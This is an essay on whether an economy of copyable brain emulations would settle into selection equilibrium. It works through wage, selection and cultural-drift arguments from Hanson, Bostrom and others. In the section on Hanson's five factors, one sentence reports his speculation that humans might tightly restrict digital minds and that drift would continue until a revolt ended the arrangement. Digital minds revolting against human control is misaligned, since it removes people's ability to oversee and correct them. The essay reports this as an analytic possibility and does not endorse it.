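# Whether rapid technological change keeps an economy of brain emulations far from selection equilibrium

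## Copyable workers and the meanings of equilibrium

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to think, talk and do its work. Older writing calls it an upload. Ems interest economists because anyone with the right file and a spare computer can duplicate such a worker. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the fullest account of an em economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects pay to fall close to the cost of running a copy, and most workers to descend from the few people best suited to that life. People disagree about whether such an economy would ever settle down, partly because "equilibrium" can mean several different things.

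*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the causal process that generates them. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. The distinction matters to an employer when the job changes, because a model that only reproduces old behaviour is then of little use.

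Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no method had recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision, and complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Work on mouse and human brains was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "likely a few decades away".

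### How one trained worker becomes many

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) treats each em as a black box. A firm can run it or copy it, but nobody understands the brain well enough to extract the part that handles music or to merge two copies that have diverged.

Copying is enough to change the labour market, though. A firm can load an existing em into blank hardware to get a second one with the same memories and habits, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. As Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First*, the new copy needs no childhood or schooling and can start work at once. Training one em in a trade can therefore supply a million workers who can practise it.

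A template is the saved state of a trained em, from which firms make working copies. A clan is all the copies descended from one original human. A clan can have many templates, since its members may train for different jobs, such as contract law and plumbing, and this year's plumber differs a little from last year's. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, like "John".

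The 2012 talk describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies at the start of his day. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day free and remembers a life of short hours, although the plumbers spent nearly all the hours they lived that day on plumbing. Whatever the other 999 learned on the job is lost. Hanson counts this loss as the drawback of short-lived copies, which otherwise cut costs by a factor of two or three. He also expects firms to want trainees who differ widely and workers who hardly differ at all, which makes sense if a firm can keep its best trainee and copy only that one.

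An em can also run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human brain to at least a million times faster. His typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. It costs about 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as a human-speed em but does 1,000 hours of thinking in that time, so an hour of thought costs the same at either speed. Most of that cost is hardware, plus energy and cooling, and the subsistence wage is the pay that just covers it.

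Subjective time is time as the em experiences it. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar month is about 82 subjective years. If the whole economy doubled every month, the typical em would see one doubling in a long lifetime, while a human onlooker would see explosive growth. Whether change is fast therefore depends on whose time is used to measure it. On Hanson's account, ems running much slower than this would see their jobs change before their careers were over.

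### Selection with two templates

Suppose two templates from one clan, A and B, are trained for the same work, and 2,000 machines run 1,000 copies of each. The templates differ in one value, meaning a lasting preference or disposition that a copy inherits from its template. A hates the thought of ending after a short job, while B thinks of it as forgetting an afternoon. This makes B a little cheaper to use, so in each round employers make 5% more copies from B than from A.

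After one round the machines hold about 1,024 copies of B and 976 of A. The arithmetic follows a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives for strategies in any large population: next round's share equals this round's share times the strategy's own rate of copying, divided by the average rate. Write p for B's share and set A's rate at 1, and the rule becomes

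p′ = 1.05p / (1 + 0.05p)

If B starts with half of the copies, its share rises to 62% after ten rounds, 92% after fifty and 99% after a hundred. If it starts as one copy in a thousand, it takes around 142 rounds to reach half, and for most of that time a headcount would hardly show it. Its share is about 1% after fifty rounds and 12% after a hundred.

A selection round is a cycle of trying templates, comparing them, and making more copies of the better ones. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a deliberate round in which thousands or millions of copies of one em go through different kinds of training and are tested, the best performers become the template for the next "generation", and the rest are deleted. Selection rounds can also happen without a planner, as when employers simply hire more of whichever template earns more.

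The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements: individuals vary, the variants leave different numbers of offspring, and offspring resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out these requirements and the objections to them. For ems, the requirements are variation among templates, differential copying, and inheritance. If any one is missing, B's value stops spreading. If the templates held identical values, a change in their numbers would not change the clan's values. If employers copied both templates equally, each one's share would stay at half.

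Ems differ from people most in what they inherit. Copies begin with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved version, whereas children resemble their parents only loosely, as Shulman notes. Experience may later change a copy, but if its employer ends it after a short job and starts again from the file, the change is lost. Later copies will then have a new value only if someone saves the changed copy as a template.

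Two known gaps in Lewontin's list matter for ems. A variant that leaves no more offspring per generation, but does so in half the time, will still take over a growing population, so the length of a selection round matters as much as the 5%. The philosopher Samir Okasha adds that the parents with many offspring must be the same parents whose offspring resemble them. If employers mostly copied B from files in which B's attitude soon wore off, and left the files in which it lasted in storage, the attitude would not spread however popular B was.

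This assumes that the value affects output. Employers have no reason to select for or against a private taste that has no effect on the work, and the debate over em values concerns values that affect output.

### Four things called equilibrium

In the most familiar meaning of equilibrium, wages equal running cost. As long as a copy can earn more than its hardware costs, somebody gains by making another, and the extra copies push the wage down. Hanson expects a rough match, with almost all wages within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once ems from about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds exist.

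A market can also be in equilibrium in the sense that no line of work yields any profit. Textbook competition produces both this and subsistence wages, but either can occur without the other once somebody controls a template. A clan could pay its copies bare running cost and still profit by making fewer of them than the market would take. Shulman thinks a clan with shared and stable values could keep to such a limit without help from the courts. In 1994 Hanson expected some clans to sell labour well above the cost of one more copy to recover a large training bill. If their price only just repaid the training, they would make no profit even though they charged more than running cost.

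Equilibrium can also mean that the best available template does each task, which low wages don't guarantee. Hanson thought that the first few dozen uploads, with their greater experience and proven record, might fill almost all the labour niches, in which case a slightly better latecomer might never get a trial.

The meaning of equilibrium that matters most for values comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot invade a population that follows it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a newcomer must do worse against incumbents than incumbents do against one another. If it does equally well, it must do worse against other newcomers than incumbents do against newcomers. Applied to ems, this idea gives selection equilibrium, a state in which no available variant, including one with different values,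 would spread.

An evolutionarily stable state can contain a mixture of strategies. In the Hawk-Dove game, two players compete for a prize worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers a loss of C, which is greater than V. No other strategy can invade a population that fights with probability V/C and otherwise gives way. A stable state may also not exist. Rock-Scissors-Paper, for example, has no evolutionarily stable strategy. If three values beat one another in the same circular way, their shares of the population could keep rising and falling indefinitely, even if technology stopped changing.

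Subsistence wages are weak evidence that an economy has reached selection equilibrium, as a hypothetical example shows. Mira is a bookkeeper with 10,000 copies, each running on its own machine. A machine costs $1 per subjective hour, and most copies close 100 ledgers an hour at one cent each, so their wages equal their running costs. Ten copies, however, come from a later save, made after a year in which Mira lost her taste for evenings with friends, and they close 105 ledgers an hour. Suppose clients keep spending $10,000 an hour in total, the number of machines stays fixed, and the copies spend all their earnings on machine time for the next round.

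Per head, the newer Miras can now pay for 5% more machines than the older ones, as in the case of A and B. By about round 142 they are half the clan. Their extra output has by then pushed the price of a ledger down to roughly 0.976 cents, so an older Mira earns 97.6 cents an hour, not quite enough to pay for her machine, while a newer one earns $1.024. Average earnings are $1 an hour in every round because neither the clients' spending nor the bill for machines ever changes. An economist who saw only the payroll would report a stable market, even as the clan changes from one that liked company into one that doesn't.

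Selection equilibrium does not guarantee subsistence wages either. A world authority that could enforce a cap on copying everywhere might keep wages above running cost, because no variant could evade the cap and spread. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could do this, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

### Resting and trailing

A population is at selection equilibrium if the share holding each value stays constant as long as tasks and technology do. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls present human nature an "evolutionary disequilibrium", since couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He argues that if technology and social organisation froze long enough for selection to reach equilibrium, the species would probably evolve preferences suited to those conditions, perhaps a direct desire for offspring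 or an instinctive aversion to birth control.

Suppose the work rewards a certain appetite for risk, and each new generation of tools rewards a slightly greater one. The population falls behind. As the gap widens, the boldest templates gain a bigger advantage over the rest, and selection shifts the population faster. If the tools change steadily and not too fast, the population eventually moves as fast as the target, and the gap between them, called the lag, stays constant.

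This is also a steady state, but the population is never at selection equilibrium. A snapshot could easily be mistaken for a resting point, since the gap and the spread of temperaments look the same from one month to the next. But a bolder template always has room to spread, and the clan's values keep changing as long as the tools do.

Hanson and Shulman argue that an economy of brain emulations (ems) would quickly reach selection equilibrium, and Bostrom treats this outcome as a serious danger. On this view, pay falls to subsistence, and the economy then fills with whatever minds and values compete best. Hanson argued in 1994 that the world had come to change too fast for Darwinian selection on human values to keep up, and that copying would let selection catch up. The opposing view accepts that ems copy quickly but holds that new technology and shifting tasks change which minds and values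 compete best even faster, so the population stays far from equilibrium for as long as those changes continue.

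## The case that an emulation economy settles quickly

Living standards have risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom thinks that copying could quickly reverse this. Even a couple who want many children can have only about one a year, and each child takes a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. Ems can be copied without that wait, so their number could double in days or less, and Bostrom does not think economic growth could keep pace. Average income would then fall until it was too low to pay for frequent copying. A government that guaranteed every em a minimum income and let all of them copy freely would soon go bankrupt.

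Bostrom presents this as a possibility while warning against assuming that evolution tends towards good outcomes. Hanson makes it his baseline forecast and says more about how pay would fall.

### A few willing workers are enough

Most people would probably refuse to make copies of themselves that worked for bare running costs, but in Hanson's 1994 account their refusal hardly affects wages. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who neither wants more people like herself nor objects to them, and who agrees to a copy whenever its life would be worth living. While lawyers' pay is high, a lender can buy the copy's hardware and take repayment out of its wages. She keeps agreeing to copies until pay falls to the lowest level she would accept for one. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their work, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her. The least demanding capable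 lawyer therefore sets the wage for the whole trade.

The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing *The Age of Em* on Econlib, quotes the two assumptions behind this, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson gave the technology site Gizmodo a fuller formula for pay in each job. Pay has to cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that work. If training a tax adviser costs $1 million, a clan that can place a million copies needs to recover only $1 from each. A clan that spends the same on training a specialist in Maltese shipping law, and can place only fifty copies, needs $20,000 from each. Pay could settle near running cost in common jobs and stay well above it in rare ones. If the work changes in a way that makes old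 training useless, clans have to pay for training again.

The same competition determines whose copies fill the economy. In his 2012 talk, Hanson expected profit-seeking firms to scan the smartest, most conscientious and best-adjusted workers, so most of the new society might be copies of a few hundred people out of seven billion. *The Age of Em* raises the figure to about a thousand people, or roughly one in seven million, each the source of a clan of copies. Hanson compares these people to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects their copies to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day for near-subsistence pay. He also expects rarer clans to face discrimination, because members of the big clans know one another so well.

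### How many copies it takes to close the gap

A standard formula gives a first estimate of how far the number of workers must rise before pay reaches running cost. Economists call it the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers, and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the wage:

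w = (1−a)·A·(K/L)^a

With technology fixed, the wage depends only on capital per worker. If a = 1/3, a common textbook value, and the first ems earn ten times their running cost, capital per worker must fall by a factor of 10^3, or 1,000, for pay to fall to running cost. If the capital stock stays the same, the number of workers must rise a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. That is ten days at one doubling a day, or ten months at one a month. The number of doublings depends heavily on a. It is fewer than seven if a = 1/2 and more than thirteen if a = 1/4.

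Equipment would grow too. The wage falls at a rate equal to *a* times the difference between the growth rates of workers and equipment, minus the growth rate of technology. If workers double every week and equipment every four weeks, the tenfold gap lasts about thirteen weeks instead of ten. Technology would have to improve by about 19% a week to keep the wage from falling.

The argument is harder to make if factories turn out workers as fast as machines, as Hanson expects. If equipment doubles whenever the workforce does, K/L never changes and the formula gives no fall in wages. The gap between wages and running costs then closes because investors can choose between em hardware and ordinary equipment. Suppose hardware is an em's only running cost, and a dollar spent on em hardware at first earns ten times what a dollar spent on equipment earns. Investors will buy em hardware until the two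 earn the same return. This happens once the workforce has grown tenfold relative to equipment, which lowers the wage to 4.6 times the old running cost and raises the return on equipment, now scarce, 4.6-fold. Owners won't rent hardware to an em for less than their money would earn elsewhere, so the rental price has also risen 4.6-fold, and the em's pay just covers it. Wages therefore reach subsistence after little more than three doublings of the workforce relative to equipment, though each worker still produces several times what a copy used to cost to run.

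Scarce hardware speeds this up. Suppose nobody can build any more machines, and an hour of an em's work is worth $10 on a machine that used to rent for $1. Ems who would accept any life that covers its costs will bid for machines until an hour of machine time costs $10. Pay then equals running cost without any added workers, because running cost has risen. The machines' owners get the surplus. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work, wages similarly converge to what the computing power needed to reproduce the work could earn in its best other use.

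This matters for values as well as wages. An em that owns its machine can still afford an afternoon off, though it gives up the $10 an hour that a tenant would pay for the machine. Ownership can therefore let a costly preference last for some time after wages stop supporting it.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the investors' choice into a full growth model. Once machines can replace human workers, investors buy worker-machines and ordinary computers until both earn the same return, which ties the wage to the price of a computer. In his numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, so wages do too, and output grows at 45% a year instead of 4.3%. His equations also imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, far slower than the doubling within days that Bostrom describes. The wage still stays at running cost at every moment,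 but only because Hanson assumes that firms can produce any kind of capital instantly, so the model is good evidence about where wages go but little evidence about how long they take to get there.

Hanson's 1994 essay gives a reason settling might be delayed. Ems could learn the theory of a trade quickly by running fast, but most learning on the job comes from working alongside colleagues, and the first ems would mostly have human colleagues, who work at human speed.

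### Epoch AI's version of the argument

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025) makes a similar argument that does not depend on emulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below what people need to live on before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

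He gives two ways that wages could fall. In the short run, AI workers might multiply faster than railways and factories, which would lower capital per worker as in the formula above. He calls this version imprecise, since AGI could also speed up construction and research. The long-run version needs something that investment cannot increase, such as land. If land is added to the production function and earns a tenth of all income, doubling workers and equipment together lowers the wage by about 7%. A tenfold fall takes 33 such doublings, during which workers and equipment grow ten-billion-fold. Technology that improves by 7% per doubling cancels the fall.

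So the long-run route works only if innovation slows. Barnett thinks innovation could keep human wages up for many years after AGI arrives, because more AI workers also means more researchers. He expects this to end as technology approaches physical limits. He also thinks regulation, or customers who prefer to hire humans, could protect wages. Similarly, in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they collapse if machines become able to do everything people can do. Automating research may raise wages, while scarce resources that can't be reproduced may make the fall worse.

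These papers use a stricter condition than the case for ems requires. Human wages fall below human subsistence only if the value of an hour's work falls below the price of food and shelter. Em wages reach subsistence once they match the rental price of the ems' machines, and investors can bring that about while output per worker is still rising. Innovation that kept human wages above subsistence for decades might therefore not do the same for ems who rent their machines.

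### From low pay to values

Suppose two clans do the same work, at $10 an hour, on machines that cost $1 an hour. Members of the first clan work every hour, and members of the second spend half their time with friends. The first clan has $9 an hour per copy to spend on making more copies, and the second has $4. Both can grow, though the sociable clan's share of the population shrinks. When pay falls to $1.50, the hard-working clan still has 50 cents an hour per copy left, but the sociable clan earns only 75 cents and cannot pay for its machines.

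Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose. It can die out, or it can survive in undiminished numbers while its share of population and wealth declines towards nothing. He regards the second as a disaster too, because the competitors use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. High pay delays extinction but does not prevent a group's share from shrinking, so selection on values can begin long before wages fall to subsistence.

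The activities at risk on this argument are those people pursue for their own sake, and Bostrom's examples include humour, love, art, sport and parenting. They were useful to human ancestors, he writes, but nothing guarantees that they will be useful to ems. He doubts that play and art would survive as signals, like a peacock's tail, which advertises fitness because only a fit bird can sustain one. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which copying makes unnecessary, and an em could prove its abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect it.

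Hanson expects a milder result. He thinks selection favours whatever gives a lineage the best long-run financial return, so it removes only the "frills" that do not raise productivity enough to pay for themselves, and keeps rest that improves the next day's work. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, Hanson says that ems could have beautiful virtual surroundings on very low pay. Another participant replies that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose to ems who attended only to the job. Hanson agrees that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but thinks they could still be luxurious. On this view, selection would not remove a preference that takes no money or attention to satisfy, even at subsistence.

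Caplan expects stricter selection than Hanson does. On Econlib (2016), he asks why firms that copy only a tiny, hand-picked group would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workers with little personal life who are content to serve. Much of *The Age of Em* predicts how ems will behave from how typical humans behave, and Caplan thinks selection this strict would make most of those predictions wrong. His objection assumes that selection is quick and powerful, and it implies that an em economy that settled quickly would be bleaker and less familiar than the one Hanson describes.

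How fast values would change depends on where the new ones come from. Hanson's 1994 essay describes two stages. In the first, falling wages select among values that people already have, and the few early uploads willing to work for the least come to dominate. Investors speed this up by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. After that, values can change only as fast as individual minds drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Hanson thinks even this could be very fast, especially if someone were willing to experiment on copies that start out identical. But the wage argument supports a quick first stage much better than a quick second one. It shows that the most competitive available values would win, but the supply of available values could keep growing long afterwards.

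### Changing before selection arrives

In the example of templates A and B, a copy with a 5% advantage needed about 142 rounds to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. Bostrom points out that competing powers might adapt before selection forces them to. A power that spends part of its output on the things that make life worthwhile may foresee losing ground to rivals that spend everything on growth, and cut that spending before any rival overtakes it. Changes that selection would take a long time to bring about could then appear immediately.

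Behaviour changes early, however, and values may not follow. A clan that gives up evenings with friends for fear of losing contracts still likes company. Once every clan has given them up, clans that miss the evenings and clans that don't may do the same work at the same cost, in which case selection favours neither. If missing friends makes a copy even slightly worse at its job, selection resumes. Otherwise, the old preference can survive in the templates and affect behaviour again whenever somebody can afford to act on it. Such an economy would look settled from the outside for as long as pay stayed low.

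Foresight also helps only if a clan can predict which traits its future work will need. Suppose a clan is deciding whether to switch now to templates that have no taste for company. The switch gains 5% a round if next year's work is closing ledgers, but loses 5% if it is bargaining with clients, which sociable ems do better. A clan that is certain the work will be ledgers gets the full 5% for moving early. A clan that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or 1%, so a modest retraining cost would make it better to wait. At even odds, the expected gain is zero, and foresight gives the clan no reason to switch.

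Defenders of quick settling can answer that some of what selection will favor is easy to predict. Leisure uses machine time whatever the job, so a clan can know that idle hours will count against it without forecasting next year's tasks. Uncertainty about those tasks would slow selection on temperaments and skills whose usefulness depends on the task far more than it would slow selection against leisure that never makes up for the machine time it uses. Hanson also thinks the world would feel stable to typical fast ems, which would make even next year's tasks easier to predict.

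### When innovation runs out

If changing technology does keep ems away from equilibrium, it does so only while the change continues. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that innovation has to end eventually, because physical resources are limited and the search for better devices and methods will at some point bring very small returns. Barnett points out that productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

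When tasks and tools stop changing, selection has enough time to reach equilibrium. Hanson expects behaviour to become nearly locally optimal, meaning that very few small changes in behaviour would help those who made them to spread, and incomes to return to near subsistence. He calls the present age, in which rich people have few children, a "dreamtime" that probably cannot last.

Hanson's exception is again worldwide control of copying. Bostrom explains why partial control fails. A country that taxes ruthless workers to support happier ones produces less than a country that doesn't, so selection continues between countries and the country with the tax loses. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could stop this. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that could enforce itself.

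A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposes a lighter rule that gives each lineage one vote and one fixed income, however many copies it makes, so that no lineage has to pay for another's copying. But suppose that 999 lineages consist of one em each and the thousandth makes a million copies. Then 99.9% of all ems belong to the thousandth lineage and must divide its single income. Nearly all ems would therefore be poor, even though the rule protects the lineages that limit their copying.

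Although the end of innovation is a strong reason to expect selection equilibrium eventually, it is only a weak reason to expect it among ems. An economy that doubled every month would take nearly 36 years to grow by Barnett's factor of 10^129, or about 36,000 subjective years for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Output is only a rough stand-in for innovation, since Hanson expects most em growth to come from making more ems and machines. But he also expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, which allows at most about 24 monthly doublings, before something stranger replaces it.

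## The case that it never settles

The case that an em economy never settles starts from the present, which Bostrom and Hanson both regard as out of equilibrium. Neither concludes that ems would stay out of equilibrium, and Hanson expects ems to be better adapted than people are today. The case is therefore a reconstruction that takes its premises from these writers and adds the inference from people to ems.

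### Low fertility as evidence

The main evidence is that people have few children. Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and most people don't. Poverty can't explain small families in rich countries, since welfare programmes would keep alive any children whose parents could not support them. People evolved to want sex and to enjoy raising children, and they can now have both without having many offspring. In a later essay, Bostrom (2009) notes that biological evolution needs many generations to change such tendencies.

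Hanson argues that farming changed people's surroundings faster than genetic selection could adapt people to them, although customs could still keep up. Religion and pressure to conform, for example, got farmers to behave in ways that felt wrong to foragers. Industry then changed those surroundings faster than even customs could adapt, which is why he calls this age a "dreamtime". Richer farmers tended to have more children than poorer ones, whereas richer people now tend to have fewer. Having fewer children might still leave someone with more descendants if each child were better placed to have children of their own, and Hanson reports some evidence that this happened when birth rates first began to fall. But he thinks it clear that fewer children now means fewer grandchildren.

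Low fertility is good evidence that people are out of equilibrium, but weaker evidence that fast change is the cause. Hanson himself gives other causes. Wealth cushions people against their mistakes and leads them to show off more, as their ancestors did in times of plenty. People also have few defences against mass-produced food, drugs and entertainment. An equally rich society that had not changed for a century might have small families too.

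Selection is also already acting on the difference. The Amish and the Haredim, religious groups that keep apart from the wider society, have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, half a million people would become 16 billion in three centuries. That is fast by biological standards, but at its recent pace the world economy would double at least fifteen times in that period.

### How much selection is enough

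Hanson later generalized the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Our Big Oops* (22 February 2025), he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the steering delay are together manageable. He argues that culture stays adaptive only if variety and selection pressure are sufficient relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast culture drifts for reasons unrelated to success.

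Hanson thinks this comparison was favorable three hundred years ago. World population doubled roughly once in a thousand years, and there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and were often destroyed by war, famine or disease if they went wrong. Today the economy doubles in under twenty years, people admire activists who push for cultural change, the world's elites share a single culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson gives no units or threshold for any of this, so we can use his condition to tell which way a change pushes a society, but not whether the society has already gone off course.

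Hanson's worry about values is limited to norms and marks of status that nobody can change alone. Selection can improve these only by favouring some whole cultures over others. He thinks selection still works well on technology and business methods, because one firm can change them while its neighbours do not.

Ems would have traits of both kinds. An aversion to ending after a short job belongs to a template, and an employer can compare two templates, as with A and B. But suppose every clan in a city expects firms to let old copies retire at a slow speed, and teams refuse to work for any firm that deletes them instead. No firm can save money by dropping the custom, because nobody would work for it. The custom's cost can be seen only by comparing the city with a rival that lacks the custom. If the rival grows 2% faster per round, it needs 35 rounds to double in size relative to the first.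 If all ems live in one city, no selection acts on the custom. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities, which would allow few such comparisons.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a GreaterWrong post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, objects to his whole worry. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. But Hanson expects the successors to build rich, healthy and peaceful societies of their own, which would then drift too. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

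An economy could also never settle because success undoes selection, as the winners grow rich and their wealth lets them survive their mistakes. Ems would probably escape this cycle, since copying would keep even successful clans close to subsistence.

### Hanson's five factors for digital minds

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post of 14 July 2024, Hanson asks whether ems and AIs of full human level would suffer from cultural drift as people do. He works through five considerations but doesn't combine them into an overall answer.

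Hanson expects ems to change much faster in every respect, with an economy that doubles every few months or less. Taken alone, this favours the view that ems never settle. He responds by judging selection and drift relative to this faster pace of change, so the speedup cancels out if all three accelerate by the same factor. But they might accelerate by different factors. If tasks changed 200 times as fast as they do now and selection only 50 times as fast, ems would be further from selection equilibrium than people are.

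Selection pressure points strongly the other way. If regulation allows free copying, Hanson expects wages to fall to subsistence, which would leave digital minds as exposed to poverty, disease and war as people were several centuries ago. A reader commenting under the post asks whether these, especially disease, would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Disease probably would be, but poverty is harder to remove, because a copy stops running if its owner can't pay for hardware. Even so, poverty removes a culture only if its members fail together or if members of a more successful culture take their places, so a custom that made every clan in the world slightly poorer would survive.

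Hanson thinks cheaper communication, finer division of labour and denser cities push towards a single world culture, but that the upheaval of moving from human to digital workers might lead different groups to adopt different customs. Because the upheaval happens only once while the pressure to merge continues, this kind of variety could fade. *The Age of Em* suggests a more lasting source of variety, since Hanson expects ems to cluster in classes that run at different speeds, each with its own culture. An em at human speed would take 1,000 times as long to finish a sentence as one in the typical class, which gives ems a reason to socialise within their own class.

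Hanson sees no reason to expect the natural rate of internal drift to be very different among digital minds, provided that they inherit both the human reluctance to change and the human admiration for people who campaign for change. Firms could slow some of this drift by going back to old template files. Bostrom thinks that uploads could also prevent random errors by checking each copy against the original. But he doubts that anyone could prevent new kinds of character from arising through learning, enhancement or new ideas, except in a static society that bans experiment. He is explaining why ruthless variants would keep appearing, but his point also supports the case that the economy never settles, because if there are always new variants to try, there may always be one that can spread.

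The last factor is human control. Hanson thinks people might severely restrict digital minds, out of general hostility or fear of "misalignment" (digital minds pursuing aims at odds with human ones). The restrictions could stop digital minds from forming their own cultures, and he expects that both they and humans would keep drifting until a revolt ended the arrangement. Ems would then stay out of equilibrium because their owners had blocked selection, which could happen even if technology never changed.

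In later posts, Hanson leans towards the view that the economy would settle. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he says he has become "a bit more optimistic", since people seem readier to let capitalism run the world of AIs than to let it run their own lives, and he thinks capitalism could drive culture hard enough to end drift. He warns that this could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or hate them so much that they force them to follow human culture. In a follow-up post, he says drift happens because capitalism changes the areas it runs too fast for the rest of society to keep up. If markets ran everything, no slower part would be left to fall behind.

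This is awkward for the reconstruction, because Hanson supplied most of its premises and now suspects that digital minds would close the gap between markets and everything else. But closing that gap would not by itself make markets settle, because all parts of an economy could keep changing at the same pace.

### Clans adapting to other clans

Economists have long had an account of why markets keep changing. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the competition that matters comes from new goods, new methods and new kinds of organisation, much more than from price cuts among firms that sell the same thing. He called this creative destruction. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They describe firms as having routines, or settled ways of doing things. Profitable firms expand, which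 spreads their routines, and firms also search for better routines or copy their rivals'. A routine's profits depend on what other firms are doing at the time.

None of these economists wrote about ems, but a template could play the role of a routine. Bostrom imagines uploads who stop doing their own arithmetic and buy it from a specialist supplier. Once that service exists, skill at arithmetic earns an em very little, although neither the em nor its clients have changed. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, written with AI assistance, Mike Randolph raises the same difficulty about Hanson's proposal. AI cultures that adapt to a market would also reshape the market that selects them, so it is unclear what they would be adapting to.

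Mutual adaptation does not always prevent equilibrium, as a small model shows. Suppose each clan either trusts strangers, checks every deal, or cheats. An honest deal is worth $1 to each side, and checking costs 10 cents. A cheat takes the whole $2 from a trusting partner. A partner who checks catches the cheat and collects a $1 penalty, which leaves 90 cents after the cost of the check. Two cheats get nothing from each other.

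Trusting clans do better than checkers while everyone is honest. Cheats do better than trusting clans, and checkers do better than cheats. If each group grows slightly faster or slower each round depending on its earnings, the three shares rise and fall in a cycle. The swings gradually shrink, by about a third each time near the balance point, and the economy settles at 60% trusting clans, 30% checkers and 10% cheats.

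If the only change is that two cheats who meet make 50 cents each, small swings grow by more than a quarter each cycle, and the economy moves away from balance although nobody has invented anything. A swing large enough to wipe out one of the three dispositions stops the cycle until that disposition reappears. This might take a long time among people, but an em economy may have the old template in storage, and someone will load it as soon as doing so is profitable.

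So clans' values can settle even though clans make up most of one another's environment. Whether they do can depend on a detail as small as how well cheats do against other cheats, which nobody can know in advance for ems. Innovation is a more reliable source of change. In the first version of the model, the equilibrium share of cheats depends on the cost of checking. If someone invents a check that costs 5 cents instead of 10, the equilibrium moves from 10% cheats to 5%, and selection starts again. Somebody else then has a reason to invent a better way of hiding fraud. In Schumpeter's account, competition itself produces such inventions, so a more competitive em economy might adapt faster but also have more to adapt to.

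### Growth eras that end early

Hanson's history of economic growth suggests a larger disturbance. He divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000, and industrial output about every 15. Each era lasted seven to ten doublings and then gave way to one that grew about 64 to 256 times as fast. A similar jump from the industrial rate would give an economy that doubled every three weeks to three months, which fits his forecast for ems. If the em economy doubled every month, another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three and eleven hours. If the em era also lasted about ten doublings, it could end within a year.

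Past transitions changed which traits helped people succeed. Foragers had norms against open dominance and hoarding food from big game. Farming favored self-control, planning and courage in war, and spread strong property rights. Industry then needed workers who would accept ambiguous orders and frequent public ranking, which Hanson thinks most farmers would have refused. In each case, people who adopted the new way of life quickly came to dominate those who kept to the old one. A disposition that suits an em economy, such as a calm attitude to short-lived copies, might be useless in an economy of minds that can merge or rewrite themselves.

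The pattern is based on three eras, and Hanson calls the regularities behind it poorly understood. Even if it holds, it shows only that no equilibrium would last, not that the economy would never reach one. Values might settle during the first few doublings of an era and stay settled until the next one began.

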